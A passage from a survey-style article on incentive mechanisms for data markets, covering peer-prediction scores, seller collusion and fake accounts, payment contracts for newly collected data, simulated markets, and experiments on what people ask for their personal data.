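In the drug example, let η be a success rate of 80%, and suppose the seller's record and the test record both show a success. The two records together raise the probability of η to about 94%, so the score is log[0.8 × 0.8 / (0.5 × 0.94)], or about 0.31 as before. Setting η to 20% gives the same score.

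Their paper corrects an error in the earlier one, which Zheng co-wrote. Chen and colleagues had concluded that when a buyer estimates the average of normally distributed data with a known variance, the score depends only on the number of records. That would have let a seller shift all of its readings without penalty. Zheng and colleagues show that the score also depends on the average. If a seller and the buyer have one reading each, and the buyer's prior and the noise both have variance 1, a seller that shifts its reading by δ lowers its expected score by δ² / 12.

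### When sellers agree on a lie

Without test data, the buyer relies on sellers to check one another, and they may agree on something other than the truth. If the clinic and the hospital both report a success whatever their records show, their reports always match and they receive $1,107 each, compared with an average of $866 if they report honestly.

A clinic and a hospital can both end up reporting success regardless of the outcome without talking to each other. If the clinic expects the hospital to do this, it will earn more by doing the same, even if its own patient got no better. *Theorist Toolbox* (2026) describes this as a general weakness of peer prediction, in which honesty is one equilibrium among many and matching reports that carry no information can pay at least as much.

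One reply is to compare each seller with many others. If hundreds of honest clinics supply records, the buyer knows the drug's true success rate almost exactly. A clinic that always reports success is then paid $577 on average, while an honest one is paid $993. Two colluding clinics cannot change these payments much, but a group that supplies most of the data can.

Another possible reply is a second payment rule that Chen and colleagues designed for sellers who deliver repeatedly. They introduced it to keep payments within fixed bounds, but it can also remove the reward for always giving the same answer. Suppose the clinic and the hospital each have one record a month about the same drug, and the drug changes every month. The rule compares the clinic's January record with the hospital's January record and also with the hospital's February record. Because the February drug is unrelated to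 the January drug, agreement between the months counts against the clinic.

In one version, let r be the ratio inside the logarithm for records from the same month and r′ the ratio for records from different months. With σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ) and y = σ(1/r), the score is

σ(1/r′) − y × log y − (1 − y) × log(1 − y).

The table compares the average scores when both sellers follow the same strategy. The two columns use different scales, so scores can be compared only within a column.

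| What both sellers report | Score from a single delivery | Score from repeated deliveries |
|---|---|---|
| Their true records | 0.066 | 1.327 |
| Always a success | 0.307 | 1.306 |
| A success one month, a failure the next | 0.307 | 1.457 |

Always reporting a success now pays less than honesty. But the two sellers can earn more than they would by being honest if they alternate their answers together, so that they agree within each month and disagree between months. The repeated rule therefore discourages sellers from always reporting a success, but not from coordinating their answers this way. It also doesn't help a buyer who wants one existing dataset.

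### People with no data, and people with several names

Because payments are never negative, the rule also pays people who have nothing to sell. Someone who invents a success without seeing any patients would receive $731 on average when compared with an honest hospital. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this problem and note that fake accounts make it worse. Two accounts controlled by one person can confirm each other's invented records and collect $2,214.

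If the buyer dropped the fixed $800, the seller of the invented record would lose about $69 on average, while an honest clinic would gain $66. But the honest clinic would owe the buyer $446 whenever the hospital disagreed, so it might refuse to take part. Protecting honest sellers from losses therefore conflicts with denying money to impostors.

Chen and colleagues, Zheng and colleagues, and *Incentivizing Truthfulness and Collaborative Fairness in Bayesian Learning* (2026) all assume that the buyer can verify identities and that each seller submits one dataset. The false-name attacks on Shapley payments therefore remain a threat here too.

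### Shared errors and inside knowledge

The score counts agreement as evidence, which makes sense only if the sellers' data is related solely through the quantity the buyer wants to know. If the clinic and the hospital treated the same patient, their records will always match, and each will receive $1,107 although the buyer has learned about only one patient. If two laboratories use the same faulty test, they will confirm each other's errors, and an accurate third laboratory will earn less for disagreeing.

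Chen and colleagues reply that the buyer should add any other source of agreement to its list of unknowns or remove the fields that cause it. For example, the buyer could estimate the chance of a faulty test together with the drug's success rate, but only if it already suspects the fault.

The opposite problem arises when the data being compared is unrelated. *Theorist Toolbox* describes a scheme for getting honest grades that failed because it compared each grader's report with a number unrelated to what the grader had seen. A grader could then do at least as well by always giving the same grade.

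A seller whose data is correct but unusual may be paid less without having a reason to lie. If the drug works for most patients but not for the clinic's, the clinic will probably receive only $354. But because the clinic knows only its own record, it believes that the hospital probably saw a failure too, so it expects to earn the most by reporting one.

That changes if the clinic knows something that isn't in its data. Suppose it has read a reliable trial showing that the drug works for 80% of patients, and the buyer hasn't. The clinic then expects the hospital to have a success, so it earns $957 on average by reporting a false success and only $504 by reporting its true failure. If it reports the false success, the buyer loses the kind of record that would have corrected an overly favourable picture of the drug.

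Zheng and colleagues prove that no score can solve this in general. In their example, the seller's data and the buyer's test data have different averages, and only the seller knows the difference. Any score that keeps the seller honest can then depend only on the number of records in the seller's data, not on their average. The paper also proves that if a seller already knows the true answer, only scores that pay the same on average for every report keep it honest. These results matter for existing data because a firm that has worked with its records for years often knows more about the subject than the records show.

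If the extra knowledge is public, like the published trial, the buyer can restore honesty by using it to update its own probabilities before calculating any scores. The clinic then has no advantage. Zheng and colleagues prove a version of this for a buyer who shows sellers part of its test data before they submit theirs. Private knowledge remains a problem unless the seller includes it in what it submits.

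### When the buyer has the wrong model

To calculate a score, the buyer needs probabilities for the unknown quantity and a model of how the data depends on it. If the model is wrong, a seller can earn more by withholding data than by submitting it. Suppose the buyer still assumes a success rate of 80% or 20%, but the sellers know that the real possibilities are 60% and 40%. A clinic with a success then estimates only a 52% chance of a success at the hospital. It earns an average of $746 by submitting its record and $800 by submitting nothing.

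*Buying Private Data without Verification* mentions a group of methods called the Bayesian Truth Serum, which do not require everyone to start from the same prior beliefs. However, these methods were designed for collecting opinions, where each person gives a short answer, and a dataset can take far more possible values than a short answer can.

*Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (2026) applies the logarithmic score to answers from language models. It scores each answer by how much it improves other models' predictions of the remaining answers. A data buyer could similarly use a language model to judge how likely one seller's text is, given another seller's. But the honesty proof would then depend on how accurate the model's probabilities were.

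Accuracy is also a concern for ordinary training data. Zheng and colleagues can calculate the score exactly for linear regression, but they approximate it for neural networks and leave the size of the error to future work. Their proof of honesty covers only the exact score, so a seller who understood the approximation better than the buyer did might find false data that it scores too highly.

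## What changes when the data has yet to be collected

Most of the rules described so far apply to data that already exists. In Agarwal and colleagues' marketplace, for example, retailers sell foot-traffic records that they gather anyway while running their shops. Agarwal and colleagues therefore assume that sellers cannot improve their data. They also assume that sellers have no privacy concerns and don't know what buyers will use the data to predict, and they leave the cost of acquiring data to future work.

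When the data has yet to be collected, the payment must also cover the cost of collecting it. Suppose 10,000 survey answers cost $1 each to collect and $500 in total to prepare for delivery, and are worth $30,000 to a buyer. One firm already has the answers from an earlier project, so its reservation price is $500. Another firm would have to run the survey, so its reservation price is $10,500.

| Flat payment | Firm that already has the answers | Firm that runs the survey | Firm that invents the answers |
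|---|---|---|---|
| $500 | Breaks even | Loses $10,000 | Breaks even |
| $10,500 | Gains $10,000 | Breaks even | Gains $10,000 |

A $500 payment is enough to release the old data but not to fund a new survey. A $10,500 payment would fund the survey, but it would also give the owner of the old data $10,000 for work it has already done. Even the larger payment wouldn't ensure that the survey takes place, because a firm earns more by making up the answers than by asking people.

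If the buyer can't tell how old the answers are, the first firm can pass them off as new. The buyer could prevent this by asking about something that has only just happened, which no earlier survey can cover.

### Hidden effort

With existing data, the difficulty is hidden information. A collector of new data can also hide effort, a problem economists call moral hazard. The collector chooses how many records to gather and how carefully, and the buyer sees only the data delivered. *Delegated Classification (2023)* describes how a firm that trains a model for a client and keeps the training data private may be tempted to do less work than it should and say that it did its best.

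The usual remedy is to pay for results. Ananthakrishnan, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Delegating Data Collection in Decentralized Machine Learning*, study a buyer who can test the finished model but cannot see how much data went into it. They assume that a model trained on n records has an average accuracy of

1 − θ − d / nᵖ.

Here θ is the error that no amount of data can remove, while d and p determine how quickly the remaining error shrinks.

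Suppose θ is 10%, d is 40 and p is 1, so that 1,000 records give 86% accuracy and 2,000 give 88%. Each record costs $1, and each percentage point of accuracy is worth $1,000 to the buyer. If the buyer could watch the collector work, it would order 2,000 records for $2,000 and have $86,000 of value left after paying for them. Any further record would cost more than the added accuracy is worth.

The buyer could promise $2,000 for a model that scores 88%, but a test on a few cases is noisy, so the collector might do all the work and miss the target by chance. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues instead propose paying a fixed amount per point of measured accuracy. Their formula sets this amount at $250 here, a quarter of what a point is worth to the buyer. The collector then gathers 1,000 records and receives $21,500 on average, and the buyer keeps $64,500, or 75% of the ideal.

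They prove that a contract of this kind secures at least 1 − 1/e of the ideal, about 63%, if the buyer knows θ or if records are cheap enough. A single test case is enough, because the collector's choice depends only on the average payment. But the contract can pay the collector much more than the work costs. In the example, the collector earns $21,500 for $1,000 of work, because it receives $250 for every point, including the 80 it could have reached with 400 records.

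Buyers still face hidden information when collecting data takes effort. A collector often knows better than the buyer how hard the task is, and it can pretend that an easy task is hard to do less work. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues find that the best contract discourages this by leaving the collector a profit on easy tasks. On hard tasks, the buyer orders fewer records than it would if it knew the difficulty.

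### Judging each worker by the others' data

A buyer without test data needs something else to compare the results with. Cai, Daskalakis and Papadimitriou (2014), in *Optimum Statistical Estimation with Strategic Data Sources*, use the other workers' reports. Each worker supplies one estimate and receives

c − d × (own report − prediction from the others' reports)²,

where the buyer fixes c and d in advance.

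Suppose two survey firms each estimate the average number of daily visitors to a shopping district. A firm that spends e dollars on counting produces an estimate with variance 4,000,000 / e. The buyer wants each firm to spend $2,000, and sets c at $6,000 and d at $1. The table shows how one firm fares if the other spends $2,000.

| Spending on counting | Variance of the estimate | Average payment | Net benefit |
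|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | 4,000 | $0 | −$1,000 |
| $2,000 | 2,000 | $2,000 | $0 |
| $4,000 | 1,000 | $3,000 | −$1,000 |

The average squared gap between the two reports is the sum of their variances. A firm controls only its own variance, so the other firm's effort changes the firm's payment but not its best choice. If the other firm spent only $1,000, the first would still do best to spend $2,000, though it would lose $2,000 on average.

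To obtain the effort it wants, the buyer sets d so that, at that level, one more dollar of work reduces the average penalty by exactly one dollar. If σ(e) is the standard deviation of a worker's error, this means

d = −1 / (2 × σ(e) × σ′(e)).

The buyer then chooses c so that the average payment just covers the worker's cost. The buyer therefore pays no more for the estimates than if it could dictate how hard everyone works.

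This result holds only if there are at least two workers or the buyer later learns the true answer to at least one question. The buyer must also know how effort reduces each worker's error. Clinton, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *A Cramér-von Mises Approach to Incentivizing Truthful Data Sharing*, object that this relationship may be unknown or may not exist.

A more serious limitation is that the model allows for lazy workers but not for lying, because every report equals the truth plus random error. In practice, two firms could agree to report the same number without counting anybody, and each would receive $6,000. Sellers can collude in the same way under peer prediction.

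The formula also works poorly for existing data. A firm that counted visitors last year for its own purposes, with a variance of 2,000, would receive the same $2,000 on average. The whole payment would be profit, and the penalty could no longer make the estimate more accurate.

### A marketplace where contributors can invent data

Chen, Clinton and Kandasamy (2025), in *Incentivizing Truthful Data Contributions in a Marketplace for Mean Estimation*, allow contributors to submit anything they like. Buyers want to know the average of a normally distributed quantity with a known variance. The broker knows what a measurement costs each contributor and how much each buyer values accuracy. It proceeds as follows:

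1. It calculates how many measurements would maximise welfare if the cheapest contributor took them all and reported them honestly.
2. It orders all but one of them from the cheapest contributor and the last one from the second cheapest.
3. It gives every buyer the combined data and sets each buyer's expected price at what honest data would be worth to that buyer.
4. It compares the two contributors' averages and lowers both the prices and the contributors' payments as the squared gap grows.

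The broker adds a fixed amount to each price and payment to offset the average gap that chance would produce between honest reports, so the adjustments average zero if both contributors are honest. Any money the buyers save comes out of the contributors' payments, so the market is always strictly balanced.

Suppose the buyers want to know the average strength of an alloy, and single test results have a standard deviation of 10 units. Each test costs one laboratory $10 and another $15. The best number of tests is ten, and they are worth $500 to the buyers in total. The first laboratory therefore runs nine tests and the second runs one.

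| Gap between the averages | First laboratory receives | Second laboratory receives | Buyers pay in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1,345.50 | $71.17 | $1,416.67 |
| 10.5 (typical) | $445.50 | $54.50 | $500.00 |
| 20 | −$1,894.50 | $11.17 | −$1,883.33 |

If the first laboratory runs n tests and honestly reports their average, it pays 10 × n dollars for testing, and its own random error adds 810 / n dollars to the average penalty. The total of these two amounts is smallest at n = 9. If the laboratory ran only three tests and invented six more with the same average, it would save $60 but add $180 to its average penalty. Reporting a different average from the one it found would not help either, because no other estimate has a smaller worst-case error.

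One test from the second laboratory is enough to keep the first honest on average, but it is an unreliable benchmark in any single sale. Even when both laboratories are honest, their averages differ by more than 20 units about 6% of the time, and the first laboratory then owes at least $1,894.50 even though it did its job. Chen and colleagues accept such outcomes and guarantee voluntary participation only on average.

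The problem grows with the size of the order. With 100 tests, the first laboratory's average penalty would be $99,000, although all the testing would cost only about $1,000. If each laboratory ran 50 tests, the penalty would fall to $1,000 and testing would cost $245 more. Chen and colleagues suggest an even split when the cheapest contributors have equal costs, but a cautious laboratory might insist on one even when costs differ.

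The honesty guarantee also assumes that contributors judge every strategy by its worst case over all possible averages. Suppose the first laboratory knows from experience that the alloy's strength is within 2 units of 500. It could then invent nine results that average 500, save $90 on tests, and reduce its average penalty by at least $57.

The broker must also know each laboratory's cost, which is the kind of fact that reservation-price payments are designed to reveal. If the broker just asked laboratories for their costs and still ordered ten tests, the first laboratory could gain $3.60 by reporting a cost of $14 instead of $10. Chen and colleagues leave both unknown costs and buyers who misstate what the data is worth to them for future work.

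### Why honesty cannot be best whatever others do

In this marketplace, honesty is a contributor's best strategy only if the other contributor is honest too. Chen and colleagues prove that no mechanism can remove this condition unless nobody collects any data.

In their proof, a contributor's rivals collect nothing and submit invented data, so the broker's only evidence about the true average is what this contributor submits. The broker must therefore pay as much for invented measurements as for genuine ones that look the same.

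The contributor can invent data around any average it likes and secure at least the worst-case payment for genuine data, without the cost of collecting it. Its best response is therefore to collect nothing. A strategy that is best whatever others do must also be best in this situation, so it cannot involve collecting data.

By the same argument, at least two contributors must collect data in any honest equilibrium. The cheapest way to arrange this is to order one measurement from the second-cheapest contributor. In the alloy example, this costs $5 more than having the cheapest contributor collect everything. The marketplace achieves this minimum cost, so no other mechanism with honest reports can produce more welfare. Cai and colleagues avoid the impossibility result only because they rule out invented reports.

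The proof depends on people saving money when they fabricate data instead of collecting it. Someone who already holds the data saves nothing by inventing a replacement, so a flat fee gives them no reason to lie, whatever others do. Clinton and colleagues note that paying everyone equally is trivially truthful but gives nobody a reason to collect more data.

Their own payments reward honesty and larger datasets, with separate versions for old and new data. Both versions use a penalty L between 0 and 1. To calculate a contributor's penalty, the broker picks one record at random from the other contributors' data and uses the contributor's own data to predict what share of the others' remaining records lie below it. L is the squared error of that prediction.

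For existing data, a buyer with a budget of B pays each of m contributors (B / m) × (1 − L). For new data, B is instead the total value of the data to the buyer. The buyer also multiplies L by a factor chosen so that one more record raises a contributor's average payment by exactly the cost of collecting that record. The factor cannot exceed 1, so the method works only if the data is valuable enough.

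This condition is hard to meet, because one more record barely changes L once a contributor has many. Suppose ten contributors each take 100 measurements at $1 apiece. The bounds that Clinton and colleagues prove for L imply that this data, which costs $1,000 to collect, must be worth at least $150,000 to the buyer. The buyer would also pay the contributors nearly all of that value, or almost $15,000 each for measurements that cost $100.

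### Where old and new data mix

The owner of an existing dataset can pad it with invented records, so part of the collector's problem also applies to existing data. Clinton and colleagues tested this with 500 genuine questions about encyclopedia articles and 500 that a small language model, Llama 3.2-1B, wrote in the same style. Adding the invented questions raised the average penalty from 0.0003 to 0.0011.

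The score therefore detected the padding, but if the buyer paid each contributor $1,000 × (1 − L), padding would cost the contributor only 80 cents on average. A contributor who could earn more than that elsewhere by claiming a larger dataset would still pad. Comparing averages, as Chen and colleagues do, can even reward padding when the data is not normally distributed. In a simulation with yes-or-no records, this comparison gave a lower penalty to a contributor who added invented records.

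Labelling on demand also combines the two problems. *An Instrumental Value for Data Production and its Application to Data Pricing* (Ai, Lyu and colleagues, 2024) compares a seller who labels whatever images a buyer submits with one who can only draw on an existing collection. They prove that in their model the first seller can charge every buyer the full value of the data, because the seller can tailor the product to that buyer's question. In one of their examples, the average of two records cuts the variance of a buyer's prediction from 2 to 2/17, as much as both records would. The difference between the two records doesn't reduce the variance, but it might answer another buyer's question.

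A seller with a fixed collection generally earns less than one who has yet to collect the data, though the difference is small if the collection covers different kinds of question evenly. Ai and colleagues assume that everybody knows how the seller produces the labels, so their model doesn't cover workers who label images at random to save time. Cai and colleagues try to prevent this kind of shirking.

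The auction in *Buying Data of Unknown Quality* is another mixed case, since the buyer decides how many records to order but each seller's quality is fixed. *Fair Data-Exchange Mechanisms (2026)* studies participants who collect data and then exchange it. In one of its three models, a participant can gain by understating how much it is willing to collect, because the others then collect more. The participant benefits from their extra data while collecting more than it announced.

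The seller of a data stream supplies both existing data and data yet to be collected. A retailer's past foot-traffic records are fixed, but the quality of next month's depends on whether it repairs a faulty visitor counter. If the repair would cost $300 and make the data worth $1,000 more to buyers, but the retailer would receive only $200 of that, it will leave the counter broken. The assumption that sellers cannot improve their data is therefore safer for an archive than for a subscription.

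New data also becomes existing data once the collector delivers it. This weakens the collector's position, because the buyer can reuse what it has received. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues consider a buyer who needs a model in each of many rounds. In their contract, the buyer pays for models in the early rounds, then stops paying and reuses one it already has. Over 10,000 rounds, it would pay for roughly the first 1,000.

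A collector can lose out even before delivering the data. Once the survey from the first example exists, the collector will accept anything above $500, so a buyer who had promised $12,000 could offer $1,000 instead. A collector that foresees this will want a binding contract before starting work.

Several buyers can share the cost of collection, since they can all use the same data. *Statistical Estimation with Strategic Data Sources in Competitive Settings (2017)* extends the payments of Cai and colleagues to competing buyers. A data source's effort depends on the buyers' combined penalty rate and is the same in every equilibrium. If 21 buyers wanted the survey, $500 from each would cover the $10,500 it costs to run and prepare. Once the answers exist, about $24 from each would be enough to release them. If competition pushes the price of this year's answers down to $24, nobody has a reason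 to pay for next year's survey.

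## Experiments with simulated markets and with people

Simulated sellers always find the most profitable lie. People may overlook it, or lie when honesty would have paid them more.

### Simulated sellers who inflate their costs

Fan and colleagues simulate a market with one buyer and three sellers. The buyer wants to estimate an average, and each seller has a noisy estimate of it. The market combines these estimates into a weighted sum. A seller's cost is its private cost factor times the square of its weight. The market picks the weights that minimise the social cost, which is the buyer's expected squared error plus the costs the sellers report.

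The simulation sets one seller's true cost factor at 5, keeps the other two reports fixed, and calculates the seller's profit for each factor it could report. The seller earns the most profit by reporting 9 under leave-one-out payments and 8 under Shapley payments. In the Shapley case, this misreport raises the true social cost by 8%.

For leave-one-out payments, the early version of the paper gives an increase of only 2%, but the formula beside that figure uses a report of 6, not 9. The increase at 9 must be at least 8%, because the weights depend on what sellers report, not on how the market pays them, and the social cost never falls as a report moves further from the truth.

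A simpler market shows where the profit from lying comes from. Suppose all three sellers have a cost factor of 5 and measure the buyer's number with a noise variance of 1. The square of that number is 3, and each unit of squared error or of seller's cost is worth $1,000. The best weight for a seller who reports ĉ is then

3 / [(1 + ĉ) × (1 + 3 × Σ 1/(1 + ĉₖ))],

where the sum covers all three sellers. The table compares an honest report with a report of 9 when the other two sellers are honest.

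| | Honest report of 5 | False report of 9 |
|---|---|---|
| Seller's weight | 0.20 | 0.13 |
| Seller's true cost | $200 | $85 |
| Leave-one-out payment | $275 | $196 |
| Profit under leave-one-out | $75 | $111 |
| VCG payment | $500 | $349 |
| Profit under VCG | $300 | $264 |
| Cost to each of the other sellers | $200 | $236 |
| Cost of the buyer's error | $600 | $679 |

The seller gives up $79 in leave-one-out payments by lying but saves $115 in costs. The market shifts some of the work to the other two sellers, whose costs rise by $36 each. The leave-one-out payment doesn't account for that increase, but the VCG payment does, so the VCG payment falls by $151 and the seller loses money by lying.

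Fan and colleagues let only one seller lie, which can understate the harm from lying. If all three sellers in the simpler market adjust to one another's lies, each ends up reporting about 8.2. Each seller's profit rises from $75 to $194, and the buyer's error costs $851 instead of $600.

With Shapley payments in the simpler market, the seller does best by reporting a cost factor of about 4.2, slightly *below* its true one, and gains only about 1%. Different costs and noise levels can therefore make the most profitable lie small or reverse its direction.

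This is partly because sellers can replace or complement each other. In Fan and colleagues' randomly generated markets, when a seller reports a higher cost, the market always uses less from that seller but may use more or less from the others. It can use less from the others when some weights are negative, which means that the market subtracts one seller's estimate to correct another's.

A second simulation by Fan and colleagues concerns the mix of text used to train a language model. The buyer can train on a fixed amount of text and must decide what share w to take from each seller. A formula predicts the model's error on the buyer's task:

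b + k × exp(Σ tⱼ × wⱼ).

Here tⱼ measures how seller j's text affects the error, and a more negative value means the text helps more. Myerson's payment was the smallest of the truthful payments, as the proof predicts. But Fan and colleagues drew b, k and t at random and trained no model, so the result only checks the algebra. In practice, a buyer would estimate these numbers by training small models on small datasets. If the estimates were wrong, the buyer would get the wrong mix even if the sellers were honest.

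### Simulated sellers who exaggerate quality

In the main simulation in *Buying Data of Unknown Quality*, described earlier, ten sellers report how many independent human labels they have per image. The buyer wants to know how often people agree with its image classifier.

A seller can gain by overstating its number of labels. Suppose that differences between images contribute 0.05 to the variance of the data, and that disagreement between people contributes 0.10 divided by the number of labels. The variance is then about 0.083 with three labels and 0.060 with ten. Because the auction fixes the payment and sets the quantity in proportion to the claimed variance, a seller with three labels who claims ten can deliver 28% fewer images for the same total payment.

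The simulation uses real human labels from a public image collection. Sellers' true label counts range from 2 to 10, and their costs per image vary tenfold. One low-cost seller reports its cost honestly but may claim any number of labels. The other nine sellers are honest about everything. The first seller's profit from each claim is an average over 5,000 random sets of rivals.

The paper compares a strict check, a lenient check and no check. The strict check rejects a delivery whenever the buyer's best estimate of quality is below the claim. The lenient check allows for sampling error and rejects a delivery only if the claim is above a 95% confidence bound.

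A second simulation uses normally distributed records, for which each seller reports a variance.

| Check | Best claim about image labels | Best claim about normal records |
|---|---|---|
| None | The highest number allowed | Not simulated |
| Lenient | Slightly below the true quality | Slightly above the true quality |
| Strict | Well below the true quality | Below the true quality, especially for noisy data |

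Under the lenient check, the small remaining errors went in opposite directions in the two markets, so a buyer can't correct for them by assuming that every seller exaggerates a little. The errors shrank as the buyer valued accuracy more and so bought more data. As the smallest possible purchase in the second simulation rose from about 15 records to 50 and then 158, the best claims moved towards the truth faster under the lenient check.

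Strict checks also drive honest sellers away. If honest data passes half the time, the seller must be able to supply precision for less than half of what the runner-up asks. In the second simulation, where unit costs range from 1 to 4, the runner-up's cost would have to be above 2, which happens in fewer than 6% of markets with ten sellers. If honest data passes 95% of the time, a 5% cost advantage is enough.

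The simulated sellers know how likely every possible claim is to pass. A real seller might misjudge the odds and claim too much or too little.

### Simulated buyers and language-model traders

Returning buyers are harder to simulate than one-time sellers. A seller in a single auction chooses one or two numbers, so a computer can try nearly every lie. A buyer who bids every month for a year can choose among a trillion sequences of bids even if only ten bid amounts are allowed, and can also respond to each month's result. Programmers therefore test a few strategies, such as always bidding low or waiting for a price cut. A defence that works against all of these may still fail against an untested one.

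Castro Fernandez used both simulations and a user study to evaluate his protections against strategic buyers, one of which is to make a losing bidder wait. Simulated buyers can repeat a strategy thousands of times, but people may come up with strategies that the programmer missed.

Language models offer another way to represent traders. *Datamart-Agent* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses them to model a data marketplace and describes its insights into market dynamics and regulation as exploratory. Such an agent might discover a strategy that nobody programmed. But it may also bid honestly only because it recognises a textbook auction, and rewording its instructions may change its behaviour. Its bids are better evidence about companies that let such agents trade for them than about companies whose managers make the decisions.

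### A random price that should make people honest

Experimenters often measure people's reservation prices with a method that Becker, DeGroot and Marschak published in 1964. The seller names the lowest price they would accept, and the experimenter draws a price at random. If the random price is at least as high as the seller's, the sale goes ahead at the random price, and otherwise there is no sale. As in Vickrey's auction, the seller's answer affects whether they sell but not what they are paid.

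Suppose someone would give up their contact details for $6, and the random price is equally likely to be anything from zero to $20.

| Price the person names | Chance of a sale | Average gain |
|---|---|---|
| $2 | 90% | $4.50 |
| $6 | 70% | $4.90 |
| $7 | 65% | $4.88 |
| $10 | 50% | $4.50 |

A person who values their data at $6 but names $10 misses sales at prices between the two that would have left them better off. If they name $2, they may have to sell for less than $6. Small misstatements cost little, as with the random prices that can deter false bids. Naming $7 costs the person about two and a half cents on average.

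In *Misconceptions and Game Form Recognition* (2014), Cason and Plott tested whether people recognise their best choice. Participants received a card worth $2 to anyone who kept it and were asked for a selling price under the random-price method. Everyone's reservation price was therefore $2, so any other answer was a mistake. Only about one in six participants came within five cents of $2. When they repeated the task after seeing the result, fewer than a third did.

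Many participants seemed to think that they would receive the price they named, which would make asking for more a sensible way to earn more money. If the random price can be anything up to $6, a person who believes this should ask for $4. Under the actual rule, asking for $4 cuts their average gain from $1.33 to $1.

When people sell their own data instead of a card, nobody else knows what the data is worth to them. Someone who asks for $15 may dislike sharing the data that much, or may be asking for more than it is worth to them as a bargaining tactic, even though the pricing rule gives them nothing to gain by bargaining.

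### Honest rules that people find hard to follow

People also misreport probabilities even when honesty pays best. This matters for markets that pay sellers according to how well their reports predict other data. In *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility* (2022), Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson studied a common rule for eliciting probabilities. The participant reports a probability q that an event will happen, then wins a fixed prize with probability 1 − (1 − q)² if it happens and 1 − q² if it doesn't.

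Suppose the true probability is 20%. Someone who reports it honestly wins the prize 84% of the time, and someone who reports 30% wins 83% of the time. But if the event happens, reporting 30% raises the chance of winning from 36% to 51%, so someone who looks mainly at the worst outcome may find the false report attractive.

The experimenters told participants the true probability so that the experimenters could recognise false reports. When participants had full information about how their reports affected the payment, more than 40% of reports were false, and only 15% of participants were honest every time. False reports tended to be closer to 50% than the true probability was. Participants were more honest when the experimenters withheld the details of the payment rule.

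A data market could try the same approach by telling sellers only that they will earn the most by being honest. That might work for a one-off questionnaire, but a firm about to hand over its customer records will want to see how the buyer calculates the payment. Sellers also can't check that honesty is in their interest unless the market publishes its payment rule.

### What people ask for their own data

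In experiments with real sales, people put very different values on their data. Benndorf and Normann (2018), in *The Willingness to Sell Personal Data*, offered laboratory participants money for personal details and explained how the data would be used. About one in six refused to sell at all, and a similar share would sell for €2.50 or less. Those willing to sell asked for an average of €15 for contact details and €19 for Facebook data.

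These averages leave out the people who refused, so they understate the price of obtaining everybody's data. An offer of €2.50 would have attracted only about a sixth of the participants, and they might not resemble the rest. Benndorf and Normann also found that their results differed from those of questionnaires in which nobody sells anything.

Refusal was even more common in *Measuring Lay Reactions to Personal Data Markets*, where more than 40% of respondents in every version of the study declined to put a price on their data. In three of the four versions, the median price was about ten times the market price. Offering people a share of the profits did not make them more willing to name a price. A truthful auction cannot elicit a price from someone who would refuse any payment.

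*Secondary Market Monetization and Willingness to Share Personal Data* (2025) examines how resale affects the prices people ask for their personal data. Participants in an online experiment answered 50 questions about their attitudes and habits. Each participant's profile listed five personality scores based on these answers, along with their name and other identifying details. Participants then decided whether to sell their profile to other people in the study.

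The experiment simplified the random-price method because people easily confuse the lowest price they would accept with any price they would accept. Instead of naming a figure, participants said yes or no to five prices, from one cent to $2.99. They made these choices under four conditions, one of which the experimenter later carried out at random. Three of the conditions were the same for everybody:

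- one recipient, with no mention of resale;
- 30 recipients, with no mention of resale;
- one recipient, who could earn money by selling the data to a third party.

When the experimenter pointed out that the recipient could profit by reselling the data, participants became less likely to sell, and those still willing to sell asked for a higher price. The number of people who would see the data did not explain the change. Further versions of the experiment, including one that drew the third party from the same pool of participants, also ruled out a special fear of third parties as the explanation.

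This interpretation depends on the random price. In ordinary bargaining, a seller who learns that the buyer will profit from resale has reason to demand a share. Under the random-price method, demanding a share only risks losing a good sale, so a higher price should reflect a real dislike of resale. But if some participants still thought they were bargaining, as many did in Cason and Plott's experiment, part of the increase could be an attempt to get more money. A yes-or-no choice at each price makes that misunderstanding less likely.

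A drawback of the short list is that it does not distinguish someone who would accept $5 from someone who would refuse $5,000, since both say no to $2.99. Most of Benndorf and Normann's participants might have rejected all five prices.

Participants could also have answered the personality questions dishonestly before deciding whether to sell. The experimenter asked those questions before mentioning any sale and told participants that no score was worth more than another, which removed the usual reasons to lie. Those reasons would usually remain in a commercial market, because regular sellers would know that a sale was coming and buyers would prefer some profiles to others.

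Other evidence on resale is mixed. The paper cites a 2019 experiment by Buckman and colleagues in which warning people that their data might reach third parties had no detectable effect on their behaviour. It also cites a finding by Collis and colleagues that people change the price they put on their data when they learn its market value. This conflicts with the proofs, which assume that each person has a fixed, privately known reservation price.

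### When the starting point changes the price

The price people put on their privacy also depends on whether they start out with it protected. In *What Is Privacy Worth?* (2013), Acquisti, John and Loewenstein gave gift cards to shoppers. One group received a $10 card that kept their purchases anonymous and could exchange it for a $12 card that linked purchases to their names. Another group started with the $12 card and could exchange it for the anonymous one.

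Both groups had the same two options, so similar shares of each group should have ended up with each card. But about half of those who started with the anonymous card kept it, while only about one in ten of those who started with the other card gave up $2 for anonymity. The shoppers were just choosing between two cards, so misunderstanding a pricing rule cannot explain this difference.

Winegar and Sunstein surveyed 2,416 Americans for *How Much Is Data Privacy Worth?* (2019). The median person would pay $5 a month to keep their data private but would demand $80 a month to give access to it. That is a ratio of 16 to one, whereas studies of other goods often find that people ask for about twice what they would pay.

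The answers were hypothetical, so respondents could demand $80 without losing an actual sale. *A market for digital privacy* (D'Annunzio and Menichelli, 2022) also used a survey, conducted in Norway, and found that the gap depended on the type of data. For less sensitive details, such as age, people would pay less to keep them private than they would want as a discount for sharing them.

If even part of the gap between what people demand to sell their data and what they would pay to get it back is real, it affects who ends up with the data. Suppose a person's data is worth $20 a month to a company, and the person would sell it for no less than $80 but pay no more than $5 to get it back. Whoever controls the data at the start will keep it, because the company won't pay $80 for it or give it up for $5. A truthful mechanism would record both of the person's prices correctly and still leave the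 data where it started, so a regulator could not use the result to decide who should have it.

### Firms as traders

Small reporting errors can cost a firm little even though it has more at stake than the volunteers in these experiments. Suppose a firm would lose $600,000 in competitive advantage by licensing a dataset, and the random price is equally likely to be anything up to $1 million. Reporting its reservation price honestly earns the firm $80,000 on average, and overstating it by 10% reduces that by only $1,800. Paying a consultant $5,000 to correct the error would cost more than the correction saved.

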